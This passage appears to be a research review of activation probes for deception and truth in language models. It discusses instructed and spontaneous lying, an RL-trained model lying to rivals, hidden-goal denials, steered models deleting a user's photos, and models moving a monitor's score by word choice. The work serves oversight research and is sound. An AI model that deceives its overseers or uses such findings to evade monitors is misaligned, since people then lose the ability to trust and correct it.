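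Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes capture intent to deceive, not the content of the text. In their view, replacing facts about whales with facts about history changes only the content, whereas a new pair of instructions changes the intent. But instructions are also content, and because the statements largely cancel out in training, the instruction pair would dominate the probe's direction even if the probe measured only the wording of the prompt. Noël's evaluation-awareness directions similarly changed little with the task but a great deal with the framing.

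The researchers' prompts could help separate intent from wording. Thirty-four of the pairs word the contrast between honesty and dishonesty differently without targeting a particular kind of deception. If the AUROC varied as much among these pairs as among pairs that target different kinds of deception, wording would be the more likely explanation.

The probes showed some match with the kinds of deception they were trained on. For each of 16 kinds, the model was prompted, in new wording, either to engage in it or to avoid it. The matching probe was among the best three for 8 of the 16 kinds, where chance would give 3. This is evidence that the probes respond to more than particular words. However, the test prompts again told the model what to do, so a probe that detected an instruction to forge something would do well on forgery even if it couldn't detect the act.

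The probe with the original prompts flagged many harmless requests for fiction as deceptive, a weakness that Parrack and colleagues had also found in probes of this type. In another example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who has been told to protect the company's reputation even if that means leaving things out. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie, which fits the result with the square brackets.

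The same pattern appears across datasets. On Gemma, the probe trained on the original prompts had an AUROC of 0.984 for a game in which the model is explicitly told to lie. On a part of MASK, where honest replies also follow pressure to lie, its AUROC was 0.374, so it tended to rate honest replies as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained on instructions about lying under pressure reached 0.697 on the same data. The researchers chose this second probe for its score on that dataset, which somewhat exaggerates the improvement. However, when they split the data in half ten times, it came out best in nine of the splits.

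### Deception in a different style

Kumar tested whether deception probes still work when the style changes, using four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The models were instructed to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely, and the probes used the activation at the last token of each reply. Because the models wrote the replies, the honest and false ones could also differ in wording. On new questions in a neutral style, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.998.

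Kumar then told the models to answer like a pirate, sarcastically, or in one of six other styles. The mean AUROC over the eight styles fell to 0.652 for the smallest model, 0.759 and 0.609 for the middle two, and 0.485 for the largest. When Kumar added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four, the AUROC was 0.979 in the 4B model and 0.983 in the 27B model. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the drop.

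The recovery in the 27B model looks larger than it was, because Kumar also changed the layer:

| Training data | Layer | Mean AUROC on the four unseen styles |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral style only | 27 | 0.485 |
| Neutral style only | 34 | 0.921 |
| Neutral style and four others | 34 | 0.983 |

At layer 34, varied training raised the AUROC by 0.062. The remaining 0.436 of the improvement came without any training on other styles, so narrow training data can't be the main reason for the collapse. Testing only in a neutral style would not have revealed the collapse, since the probes at both layers were nearly perfect there.

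Kumar also considered whether the probes merely detect uncertainty, since a model that is lying might spread its probability over more possible next tokens. Across the four models and three datasets, the correlation between this spread and the probe's score never exceeded 0.454, and removing the spread's contribution lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004. This is good evidence against the explanation, but it doesn't rule out a separate effect of how expected the reply was. When von Klinski and colleagues used examples in the prompt to make false answers more likely than true ones, the AUROC of the probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fell to 0.399.

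The recovery could mean that the probe found a real signal of deception, or only that it became better at reading text. The words of the reply alone probably don't explain it, since Kumar's TF-IDF classifier had an AUROC of only about 0.48 to 0.56, depending on the model. This makes sense, because a false answer about a capital city looks much like a true one. The probe's lead over the classifier is larger in the larger models, which Kumar takes as a sign that they encode deception in ways increasingly distinct from surface text. But the system prompt reveals whether the reply is deceptive, and the activations the probe reads reflect that prompt too, so the lead could also come from the text of the prompt.

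The failed lies suggest that the system prompt is the more likely source of the probe's signal. In 29 to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model gave the correct answer despite being told to lie. The probe separated these correct answers from honest ones as well as it separated actual lies, with AUROCs of 0.998 to 1.000 in the two models Kumar checked. It therefore gives a high score when the model has been told to lie, whether or not the model does so. Kumar thinks the probe most likely classifies the prompt, although a failed intention to deceive would produce the same result. If the probe does classify the prompt, training on more styles may have taught it to recognise the instruction to lie in any style.

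Computing an AUROC for successful lies against failed ones could answer the question more directly. A value near 0.5 would suggest that the probe measures only the instruction, while a high value would show that it also responds to what the reply does. Kumar's two AUROCs don't measure this difference. If honest answers scored 1, failed lies 5 and successful lies 8, both AUROCs would be 1, even though the probe also distinguished successful lies from failed ones.

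### Misleading without saying anything false

A model can follow an instruction to deceive without stating a falsehood. If asked what hippos eat, it could reply that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey such as antelope, which implies that hippos hunt without stating it. A probe for deception should detect this, but a probe for falsehood might miss it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) draws a similar distinction between a feature that is active whenever a model deceives and one that separates true from false statements, whoever made them.

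Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested truth probes on 97 questions, each with an honest reply, a lie, and a misleading reply that wasn't false. One set of probes was trained on bare statements labelled true or false, and another on the same statements presented as answers to questions. The table shows how often the probes classified each kind of reply as false, across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

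| Training text | Lies | Misleading replies | Honest replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare statements | 79–84% | 47–57% | 18–28% |
| Questions and answers | 65–84% | 64–83% | 5–19% |

The probes trained on bare statements missed about half of the misleading replies, so a monitor for falsehood would miss much of this kind of deception. Yet they flagged misleading replies at least twice as often as honest ones, so they weren't responding to literal falsehood alone. The probes trained on questions and answers caught more of the misleading replies. Berger suggests these probes may have detected the communicative function of a reply, or its deceptiveness.

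A simpler explanation is that the misleading replies don't answer the question. In the training dialogues, only the true statements are good answers, so a probe could learn to flag bad answers of any kind. Berger could test this by adding irrelevant replies that mislead nobody, such as "Hippos spend most of the day in the water," which a deception probe should not flag.

The experiment separates falsehood from misleading text, but it doesn't test for intent to mislead, because Berger supplied all the replies and the models only processed them. In another part of the study, the models chose among the three replies. When told to deceive without lying and shown two examples, Gemma-2-9B picked the misleading reply for 74 of the 97 questions. Activations recorded during that choice would be better for studying intent.

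### Deception without an instruction

If a deception probe detects only instructions to lie, it should fail when a model deceives without being told to. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama-3.1-70B scenarios with an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so, and used a language model to judge the replies. A probe trained on instructed deception separated deceptive from honest replies with an AUROC of 0.918, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous deception. The directions for the two kinds of deception had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, far above chance. This is the best evidence here that a probe trained on instructed deception can detect more than the instruction.

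But the transfer was incomplete. Another probe, trained to distinguish instructed fabrication, omission and honesty, correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions. Other detectors do worse. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a detector that was almost perfect on prompted deception but barely distinguished spontaneous deception from truthful replies.

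Luikham also read the activation at the last token before the reply, where even a probe trained on spontaneous deception reached only 0.604. This makes it unlikely that the later success came mainly from some scenarios provoking more deception than others, since the probe could have used those differences before the reply began. But the signal appears together with the words of the reply, so the probe may be detecting an act of deception as it happens or just the evasive language the model uses to carry it out.

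### Two replies to the same text

To isolate the act, researchers would need honest and deceptive replies on the same topic, in the same style and after the same text. Suppose an agent has access to a log of its error rate, and a manager asks for the figure:

| | Reply: "The error rate was 12%." | Reply: "The error rate was 3%." |
|---|---|---|
| The log shows 12% | Honest | Deceptive |
| The log shows 3% | Deceptive | Honest |

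In each row, the text before the reply is the same and the replies differ by one number. Each number is honest in one row and deceptive in the other, so word counts can't predict the label. A probe could still succeed by detecting any contradiction between the log and the reply. To test for this, researchers would add conversations in which the manager asks for an invented figure for a training exercise. Those replies would contradict the log without deceiving anyone, so a deception probe should give them low scores. The model should also write the replies itself, for example by answering the same prompt many times, because a lie that someone else inserts is not the model's act.

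Von Klinski and colleagues kept the persona prompt and the question the same in their comparison, but they inserted the true answers themselves. *Caught and Corrected*, a company blog post by Glover on three Gemma 3 models and Llama-3.3-70B, comes closer to testing the act of deception. In 48 scenarios, the model discovers an inconvenient fact and someone asks about it, with no instruction to lie. Glover ranked deceptive replies only against honest replies in the same scenario, and tested the direction on scenarios not used to build it. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.97, compared with 0.58 to 0.68 for length alone.

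But the text before the reply may not have been exactly the same. If it had been, all the replies in a scenario would share one activation at the last prompt token, and a probe there would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Glover reports 0.45 to 0.59, which is close to chance. Any differences in the prompt therefore probably contributed little, unless the figures come from a comparison across scenarios.

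The wording of the replies is a bigger problem. In one scenario, the agent's true error rate is 12%. In a deceptive reply, the agent mentions "a slight uptick" and promises a return to normal, while in an honest one it gives the number. A probe could learn to associate vague reassurance with deception and plain figures with honesty, and that association would carry over to new scenarios. Testing a TF-IDF classifier on the same held-out scenarios would show how well such phrases alone distinguish deceptive replies from honest ones.

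Steering along Glover's direction raised the share of honest replies from at most 7% to between 77 and 99%, even when the prompt ordered the model to hide the problem. The direction affects what the model discloses, but one example suggests that it may not represent honesty. The product's battery loses about 40% of its capacity in six months, but the steered model told the customer that it "degrades completely" and was "unfixable". The grader scored this exaggeration as fully honest. The direction may make the model report bad news whether or not the details are true.

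A single model produces identical activations for identical text, so its lies and true statements must differ somewhat in wording if a probe is to separate them. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) instead compared two models that gave the same denial of a hidden goal. The denial was a lie from one model and true from the other, and the probe separated the two cases with an AUROC of 0.995.

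## Holding the text fixed and changing the model

If researchers extend Hollinsworth and colleagues' comparison from one shared denial to a whole shared transcript, every condition contains the same tokens. No text-only classifier can then distinguish the conditions better than chance, because it receives the same input in each. Any difference in score must come from the model's weights or from edits to its activations during the run.

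Holding the text fixed while changing the model is the strictest control on text. It rules out wording, topic, length and format as explanations for a difference in the readout, but it doesn't show what the difference means.

### Live and replayed readings

The control is valid only if replaying a transcript gives the same activations as writing it. When Haralambiev replayed a model's own response, the probe's scores matched the earlier "live" readings at every layer.

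The match is less informative than it sounds, because the live score also came from a separate pass over the finished response, so the check ran the same calculation twice. A direct test would save the activations while the model generates each token and compare them with those from a replay. Any rounding differences are likely to be small. When Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, ran the same prompts on two types of graphics processor, the log-odds of the models' answers differed by at most 0.10 and correlated above 0.998.

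A "live" reading therefore captures no state beyond what researchers can recompute by running the model on the same tokens. If a probe scores a model's own text differently from text that a researcher inserted, the difference comes from the tokens. Researchers can also save a conversation and read it later with a new probe or another model. They have to save the tokens as well as the text, because splitting the text again may produce different tokens, and they have to include the system prompt and any hidden reasoning. If they steered the model during the conversation, they also have to apply the same vector during the replay.

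### Injected states and a known positive

Adding a vector to the activations is the most direct way to change a model's state without changing the text. Ferrara (2026) did this in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* to test whether models can report an injected state. The main vector came from Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, who built a "pain" direction by contrasting descriptions of pain with matched descriptions of fear, sadness and other states.

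Ferrara added the vector at every token while a model read a neutral task and wrote its answer. Other runs used vectors for sadness or fear, random vectors, or no vector. Ferrara then asked the model in a new turn whether anything had changed. The options were pain, sadness, fear, a push without emotional character, or nothing.

Steering changed most of the answers, so the transcripts differed between conditions. To separate the effect of the changed words from that of the vector, Ferrara ran each finished transcript through the model twice, once with the vector re-applied to the task and answer and once without it. A probe read the activations at the last token before the report, which Ferrara never steered directly. The table shows how accurately the probe distinguished pain from sadness, where chance is 50%.

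| Model | Probe, vector re-applied | Probe, no vector | Reports naming injected pain | Reports naming it after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 58–62% | 4 of 1,440 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99–100% | 72–74% | 0 of 1,440 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 62–66% | 0 of 1,440 | 100% |

Without the vector, the probe could use only the altered wording of the answers and did modestly better than guessing, so most of its accuracy came from the vector. Comparing layers in Llama shows the same thing. The vector entered at layer 16, so attention could first carry it to the last token at layer 17. When identifying which of seven conditions applied, probes were right only 37 to 46% of the time up to layer 16, but more than 99% of the time from layer 17 onwards.

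The probes show that a trace of the vector reached the position where the model forms its report, but not that the trace represents pain. In another test, probes distinguished five conditions, one of which was a random vector, with at least 94% accuracy. A vector without emotional meaning can evidently leave a readable trace too.

The models hardly ever reported the state. Llama reported pain four times with the vector, but this is weak evidence because it also named pain in three of the same 120 trials without the vector. The lack of reports could have a trivial explanation, such as a bad question or information that never reached the report. So Ferrara included a known positive, a case in which the method should find the effect if it works at all.

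For the known positive, Ferrara trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to report the injected condition. The assistant's answer was always the one the model had written without steering, so the text was identical in every condition and only the injected vector indicated which report was correct. After training on 80 tasks, the models reported pain correctly on all 40 held-out tasks. Without the adapter, they named none of the injected emotions on these fixed transcripts.

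This rules out the trivial explanations, but it doesn't show that the untrained models had an ability they weren't using. Ferrara notes that the adapter may have created the reporting computation. Adapters trained on six directions also generalised badly to five others. With the wording used in training, they named the new directions in 0% of trials in Llama and at most 6% in Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen called sadness "pain" every time. The adapters had apparently learned to recognise particular vectors, much as a probe does.

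Even when the vector stayed on while the untrained models answered the question, they named pain in at most 1.9% of trials at about the strength Tagliabue and colleagues had used. At 2.5 times that strength, Llama named pain in 37.8% of its reports, but it also found pain in a neutral passage by someone else 38.3% of the time. Without that comparison, Llama's reports of pain could easily have been mistaken for reports about its own state.

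The vector did change the models' behaviour. Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between a button that deleted the user's photographs and one that turned on a desk lamp. It never deleted the photographs without a vector, but did so in 80.2% of trials with the pain vector, 29.2% with the sadness vector and 22.5% with a random vector. A model's behaviour can therefore change greatly while it generates reports that nothing has happened.

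These results may not apply to states that arise naturally. Ferrara's vectors were 0.3 to 1.5 times the typical length of an activation, which is 6 to 30 times the relative size of those in Sofroniew and colleagues' blackmail experiment. The "pain" label is also doubtful. When Ferrara steered Llama along the vector and had it complete "I feel:", the model produced words such as "guilty" and "ashamed", but no word for physical pain. At the late layer that Ferrara measured first, an insult aimed at a coworker raised the pain score more than the same insult aimed at the assistant, although the order was reversed in some earlier layers.

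A model that doesn't call this state pain may therefore be right. But a mistake in the label "pain" can't explain why the models mostly reported no change at all.

Researchers can at least check whether a steered activation's score also occurs without steering. In his steering experiments, Laubrock recorded how many steered activations had scores between the 1st and 99th percentiles of those measured without steering. But a steering vector can keep the score within its normal range and still produce an unnatural combination of scores. For example, a high "calm" score and a high "terrified" score may each be common but hardly ever occur together.

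### One text and two checkpoints

Instead of editing activations, researchers can give the same text to two checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model's weights. Laubrock compared six base models with their post-trained assistant versions. Both versions of each model read the same German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries, and classified each one as written by a human or an AI.

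The study measures performance by d′, a rescaled AUROC. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. A d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, and a d′ of 2 to an AUROC of 0.92. A negative d′ means the ranking is wrong more often than right.

Laubrock trained a probe for authorship on one checkpoint and tested it on the other. When the probes read activations averaged over the text itself, switching checkpoints lowered d′ by at most 0.15 on average at any depth. At the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, switching lowered d′ by an average of 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers. Post-training thus seems to have largely preserved how the model represents the text while reorganising the activations from which it answers.

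The first half of this conclusion needs a qualification, because most probes on the newspaper segments and textbook summaries were already at the highest d′ the method can measure, which would have hidden a small change. The chat messages are a better test, and the largest loss in d′ there was 0.16. But a classifier based on word frequencies reached 1.73 on the chats, within the probes' range of 1.30 to 2.48, so the probes may have transferred well because both checkpoints encode the same wording.

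A score read at the colon after "Assistant" is more likely to show what training has changed than a score averaged over the user's text, which may hardly differ between two models that behave differently. But a probe from another checkpoint is least reliable at that colon. Suppose the base model's average activation is (4, 1) for AI texts and (2, 1) for human texts. A probe along (1, 0) separates these averages by 2. If post-training moves them to (3, 3) and (3, 1), the same probe gives both the same average score, although a new probe along (0, 1) would separate them by 2.

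In Laubrock's study, new probes could still detect authorship at the answer position after post-training, though in four of the six model families they did worse on at least one type of text. The old probes therefore failed partly because the models arranged the information differently, not only because some of it was lost.

A score can also change between checkpoints for reasons unrelated to the concept. If post-training adds the same vector to every activation, a "deceptive" score might rise from 2 to 5 on a suspicious transcript and from 0 to 3 on a recipe. Running both checkpoints on unrelated texts would reveal this shift. Laubrock avoided the problem by standardising each checkpoint's activations separately, which removes such shifts but would also remove a real change that affected every text equally.

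Laubrock also copied activations from one checkpoint into the other while both processed the same prompt. The table gives the d′ of the answers on the textbook summaries after layer 16 activations were swapped between the base version of Apertus, an open model, and a version trained to imitate example dialogues.

| Model that answers | No exchange | Other model's activations on the text | Other model's activations on the question after it |
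|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.42 |
| Fine-tuned | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.41 |

Exchanging the activations on the text changed little, while exchanging those on the question nearly reversed the two models' results. By layer 16, attention has already carried information from the text into the question's activations, so the result doesn't mean that the text's activations were irrelevant. At lower layers, they accounted for some of the difference in Apertus. The value of −0.42 is also worse than either intact model's, so combining two models' activations can evidently produce an effect that neither model shows alone.

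For negated statements, post-training also changed how the models read the text. The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus judged sentences such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" poorly, with a d′ of 0.80 and −0.88 respectively, although new probes at the answer position could separate true from false perfectly. Fine-tuning raised d′ to 3.36 and 4.54. In OLMo 2, copying only the fine-tuned model's activations on the statement into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement.

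Truth probes trained only on statements without a negation changed even more. On the negated statements, their d′ was −1.28 in base OLMo 2 and −1.43 in base Apertus. After fine-tuning, probes built the same way reached 0.69 and 3.05. Laubrock suggests that the base models' probes detected whether a city and a country belong together and ignored "not". The sentences were the same, so the reversal must have come from the weights.

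A base model and its post-trained version differ in many ways, so it is hard to connect a difference in score to a particular change in disposition. Laubrock's last experiment narrowed the differences by fine-tuning copies of OLMo 2 on the same 20,000 conversations and about 2,000 news texts. Some copies learned from correct labels for who had written the news texts, and others from random labels. Answers on the newspaper segments then had a d′ of 2.18 for the copies trained on correct labels and −0.06 for those trained on random labels. Only the labels differed, so fine-tuning in general can't explain this gap. Researchers could use matched copies in the same way to test whether a "deceptive" score responds to training that makes a model deceive.

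### Choosing words or controlling activations

A model might also change its own score during a conversation, but the score can change simply because the model writes different sentences. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) separates this effect from control over the activations themselves. Its method resembles neurofeedback, in which people see a measurement of their brain activity and try to change it.

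The researchers told one model, the writer, to raise or lower a score computed from the activations of a second model, the subject, as it read the writer's text. The writer saw the score after every sentence. Five models took turns in both roles, and each was also paired with itself. The experiment used 42 scores, most of them chosen to be hard to guess from the text.

If a model could use privileged access to its own activations, it should move its own scores more than an equally skilled outsider could. The researchers estimated the expected effect from the pairs of different models:

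expected effect = average effect + writer's skill + subject's sensitivity

For example, if the average effect is 5 points, a model that is 12 points better than average as a writer and 3 points more sensitive than average as a subject should move its own score by 20 points. If it moved its score by 26 points, the extra 6 would be evidence of privileged access.

By turn 20, Gemma-4-31B moved its own scores by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, on a scale where 98% of reference sentences fall within a 100-point range. The other three models barely moved theirs. Gemma and Qwen moved other models' scores by similar amounts, and no model did significantly better on itself than expected. Gemma and Qwen had apparently learned from the feedback which sentences worked. A score that rises as instructed is therefore little evidence that a model can control its activations, even if it is hard to tell from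 the text what the score measures.

A skilled outsider can't rule out one kind of control, in which the subject changes how it processes a sentence, whoever wrote it. To look for this, Baldelli and colleagues inserted the same sentence as the model's reply at every turn. They also ran sessions with random scores in place of the real ones, and calculated

control = (real − random, when told to raise) − (real − random, when told to lower)

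Suppose that at some turn, when the model is trying to raise the score, the score is 56 with real feedback and 55 with random feedback. When the model is trying to lower it, the score is 53 with real feedback and 54 with random feedback. The difference between real and random feedback is 1 point in the first case and −1 in the second, so control is 1 − (−1), or 2 points. The subtraction removes the effect of the instruction by itself and any effect of real feedback that is the same under both instructions.

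After 30 turns, control was 1.8 points in Qwen3.5-27B, 1.1 in Qwen3.6-27B and 0.4 in Gemma-4-31B, and within 0.2 points of zero in the other seven models. These effects are real but far smaller than those the models achieved by choosing words. The design is also looser than Ferrara's known positive because it fixes only the scored sentence, while the instructions and displayed scores before it vary. Any control an unedited model has over its activations on the sentence must work through this earlier text, since its weights don't change.

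When the researchers repeated the experiment with probes for deception and other safety-related concepts, the scores on the fixed sentences drifted by tens of points over a session, whether the feedback was real or random. This calls for caution with per-turn curves such as those for the Assistant Axis, which can move a long way even if the model outputs the same sentence every turn, because the conversation before it keeps growing.

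### Text the model would not have written

Fixing the text can create its own problem, because a transcript that is natural for one model may be improbable for another. The activations may then partly reflect how improbable the text is for the model. Von Klinski and colleagues found such an effect in a deception probe, which gave high scores to truthful replies that were out of character.

In Ferrara's known positive, the fixed answer was usually not what the steered model would have written, since steered and unsteered answers differed in at least 79% of tasks in Llama. The adapter may have used this mismatch between the state and the text, which would be missing when a steered model writes its own answer.

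Laubrock also gave every checkpoint the same plain prompt, although post-trained models normally receive text in a chat format. This mismatch doesn't seem to explain the main result. Averaged over all models and types of text, the answers had a d′ of 0.09 in the base models and −0.25 in the post-trained ones. The post-trained average fell further, to −0.35, when those models received their usual chat format.

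Researchers can measure how improbable a transcript is under a model by averaging −log₂ p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model assigned to each token. If one model assigns every token of a denial a probability of 1/2 and another assigns every token 1/16, the averages are 1 and 4 bits. Researchers could restrict the comparison to transcripts with similar averages under both models.

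They could also have each model read both its own text and the other's, as in Baldelli and colleagues' grid of writers and subjects. Suppose the scores are:

| Text written by | Score in model A | Score in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 7 | 5 |
| Model B | 6 | 4 |

Model A scores 2 points higher on both texts, so familiarity with its own writing can't explain the difference. If the second row were 5 and 7, each model would score higher on its own text, and familiarity would be the more likely explanation.

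Both remedies require texts that either model might plausibly write. If an honest model would almost never write a particular lie, that is because of the disposition the researchers want to measure. Matching the probabilities would then remove the transcripts on which the two models differ most.

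## Whether a direction keeps its meaning as the context changes

Points on a per-turn curve are comparable only if the direction measures the same thing at turn 15 as at turn 1. Lu and colleagues, for example, computed their drift curves with one fixed direction. Laubrock's probes often failed at the answer position when he moved them to another checkpoint, which had different weights. The weights stay the same during a conversation, but the context grows with every turn, and a model may represent the same property differently as the context changes.

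### A fall without a change in disposition

Suppose a model's disposition to act as an assistant has a strength of 5 throughout a conversation. At turn 1, the model represents it along the direction (1, 0), so the activation is 5 × (1, 0) = (5, 0). By turn 15, the direction has rotated to (0.6, 0.8), so the activation is (3, 4). A researcher who fitted the direction at turn 1 gets a score of 5 at turn 1 and 3 at turn 15, as if the disposition had weakened by two fifths.

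If the disposition had fallen to 3 without any rotation, the activation would be (3, 0) and the score would again be 3, so the curve is the same in both cases. A direction fitted at turn 15 would give the correct value of 5 in the case with rotation, but fitting a new direction at each turn causes other problems.

### Factuality before and after a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied a direction for factual answers in Gemma 3 27B. They used yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". A logistic regression learned to separate factual from non-factual answers using the activation at the answer token. Because the researchers supplied both answers, they could also score the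 one the model wouldn't have given. They summarised the result as

margin = sum over questions of (score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer)

A negative margin means that the direction ranks the false answers as more factual.

The first version of the direction failed in a game of opposite day. A user declared the game, and the model answered two sample questions falsely. The margin on new science questions was then negative. The direction may have measured which answer was appropriate, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data, still labelled by the truth, and refitted the direction.

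They then replayed two conversations that other models had written or taken part in. In one, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative in both cases. The pattern was similar across all the layers where the direction worked at all. (The stability of the general questions is slightly less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose the layer partly by its performance on such questions in these conversations.)

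The model's own answers changed in much the same way. The table shows how often they were correct.

| Questions | No earlier context | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
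| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

So the direction still measured something, and it may have been the same thing throughout, such as what the current speaker sincerely claims. Someone playing opposite day knows that the Earth is smaller than the sun, so the added training data made the regression insensitive to playful reversals. But the character in the chakras conversation presents its claims as its real view, and the training data had no examples where a speaker's sincere view differed from the truth. A direction that measures sincere claims would also explain why results on the general questions were stable, since a character that claims to be a god can still agree that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum.

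### Role-play or changed belief

Lampinen and colleagues think the model adapts its representations to the role it is playing, and they doubt that its underlying knowledge changes. One of their reasons is that replayed conversations had much the same effect as a conversation in which Gemma wrote its own replies. This is weak evidence, because a belief the model picked up from the context would appear in a replay too.

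Their best evidence comes from a scripted argument in which two copies of a model disagree about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side the model was voicing, which a lasting belief wouldn't do. The effect in the chakras conversation was also partly reversible. When the user asked the model to review its replies and the script had it criticise them, the margin for the chakra questions moved back towards the truth but didn't become positive again.

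Subject matter alone had much less effect than the conversations did. After the model had apparently written a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin for questions about the story hardly changed. A story about a language model that becomes conscious shifted it somewhat more. These results show that the direction doesn't just respond to unusual claims in the context. They don't completely separate role from content, because a story also differs from a conversation in format and in how often the assistant asserts a claim in the first person.

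Role-play sometimes has a smaller effect. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama-3.3-70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They scored false claims that the figure would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". With a system prompt, the model always adopted the character's identity, but its truth scores changed little. The character didn't reverse true and false, but it did have some influence. For all 15 characters, truth scores held up better for claims the character would have accepted than for equally false claims the character would have rejected.

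This counts against the idea that truth directions in general measure what the speaker sincerely claims. But Sturgeon and colleagues mainly scored standalone statements in the user's turn, while Lampinen and colleagues scored the assistant's own answers after it had argued for a position over several turns. Placing the statements in the assistant's turn didn't significantly change Sturgeon and colleagues' results, so the long argument may matter more than whose turn the statements are in. Applying both methods to the chakras conversation would test this directly.

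Context can also change what a direction does when researchers steer with it. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a direction to activations just before the answer to predict whether the correct answer was "Yes". On the chakra questions, adding it made the model more likely to say "Yes" when there was no earlier context, but less likely after the conversation. On the consciousness questions, its effect was similar in both contexts. A successful steering experiment on short prompts therefore doesn't establish what the same vector will do at turn 15. The margins came from a different direction, however, so the reversal doesn't explain them.

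### Truth and the prescribed answer

The opposite-day problem is an example of a more general one. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrates it with a game in which the system prompt gives the model a secret bit. The model should reveal the bit to an ally and tell a rival the opposite. If the bit is 1, the model should tell an ally 1 and a rival 0.

Suppose researchers fit a truth probe only on conversations with allies. The true bit and the prescribed answer are the same in every example, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. With rivals, the two labels are always opposite, and therefore

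AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. In conversations with rivals, a probe fitted on allies then had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth and an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe fitted on both allies and rivals recovered the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000, so the first probe's low score for the truth does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or no longer represented it.

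The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not account for the whole improvement. The prompt states the bit outright, so the probe may also have detected a copy of it. The experiment also did not show that the model used what this probe measured. Steering Gemma along the new direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the layers and strengths tested.

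Per-turn scores have the same weakness. Researchers often fit a direction on short exchanges in which the model behaves as intended, then apply it to long conversations in which the model may not. If the score reverses at turn 12, this may be because two properties that occurred together in the short exchanges no longer do.

### A frozen direction or a new one at each turn

Researchers can fit a direction once and freeze it, or refit it whenever the context changes. Jayabahu compared the two methods on Llama-3.1-8B, using 15 instructions to deceive rivals. Jayabahu fitted the frozen probe on allies under one reference instruction. For each of the other 14 instructions, Jayabahu fitted a new probe on allies and tested both probes on rivals.

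The refitted probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while the frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Under one instruction, both probes classified every held-out ally example correctly, but on rivals the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. How often the model lied doesn't explain the spread in the refitted probes' AUROCs. The model lied to rivals in 80.3% of cases under one instruction and 80.5% under another, yet the refitted probes' AUROCs were 0.998 and 0.080, respectively.

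A likely reason is that many directions separate the ally examples perfectly, and small changes in the activations determine which one the regression finds. Freezing the probe avoids this variation but makes every result depend on the reference instruction. If Jayabahu had frozen the probe with the AUROC of 0.080, that probe might have measured the prescribed answer under many of the other instructions too. Jayabahu didn't try other reference instructions.

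A refitted probe sometimes works better than a frozen one. In a harder version of the game, the model had to infer the bit from a rule about which of two queues was longer. Frozen directions from the original game, fitted on both allies and rivals, fell to an AUROC as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000 by layer 24.

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, found a similar failure in conversations. They trained probes to detect single questions that can't be answered, such as a maths problem that omits a quantity. They then tested the probes on 423 conversations in which a user reveals a task's requirements one turn at a time. A probe that measured missing information should have stopped flagging the conversation once the user had supplied enough.

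In three of four models, the frozen probes had AUROCs of only 0.20 to 0.55 in the middle and late layers. In 74 to 98% of conversations, the frozen probe indicated one or two turns too early that the user had supplied enough information. The direction for missing information in conversations was 57 to 81° from the span of the single-question directions. Refitted probes reached AUROCs of 0.925 to 0.935, which might suggest that the model had the right information throughout, in a rotated form.

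However, the refitted probes may have learned something simpler. Missing information is more common early in a conversation, and a turn's relative position alone predicted it with an AUROC of 0.934. Among conversations at the same turn, the refitted probes averaged 0.79 to 0.81, no better than a TF-IDF classifier that saw only the user's messages and scored 0.79. The researchers therefore don't claim that the probe captures more than the text does.

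The readout from a frozen direction can change because the property changed or because the model now represents it differently. Refitting the direction can account for the change in representation, but the new direction may also pick up anything else that separates the labelled examples at that turn.

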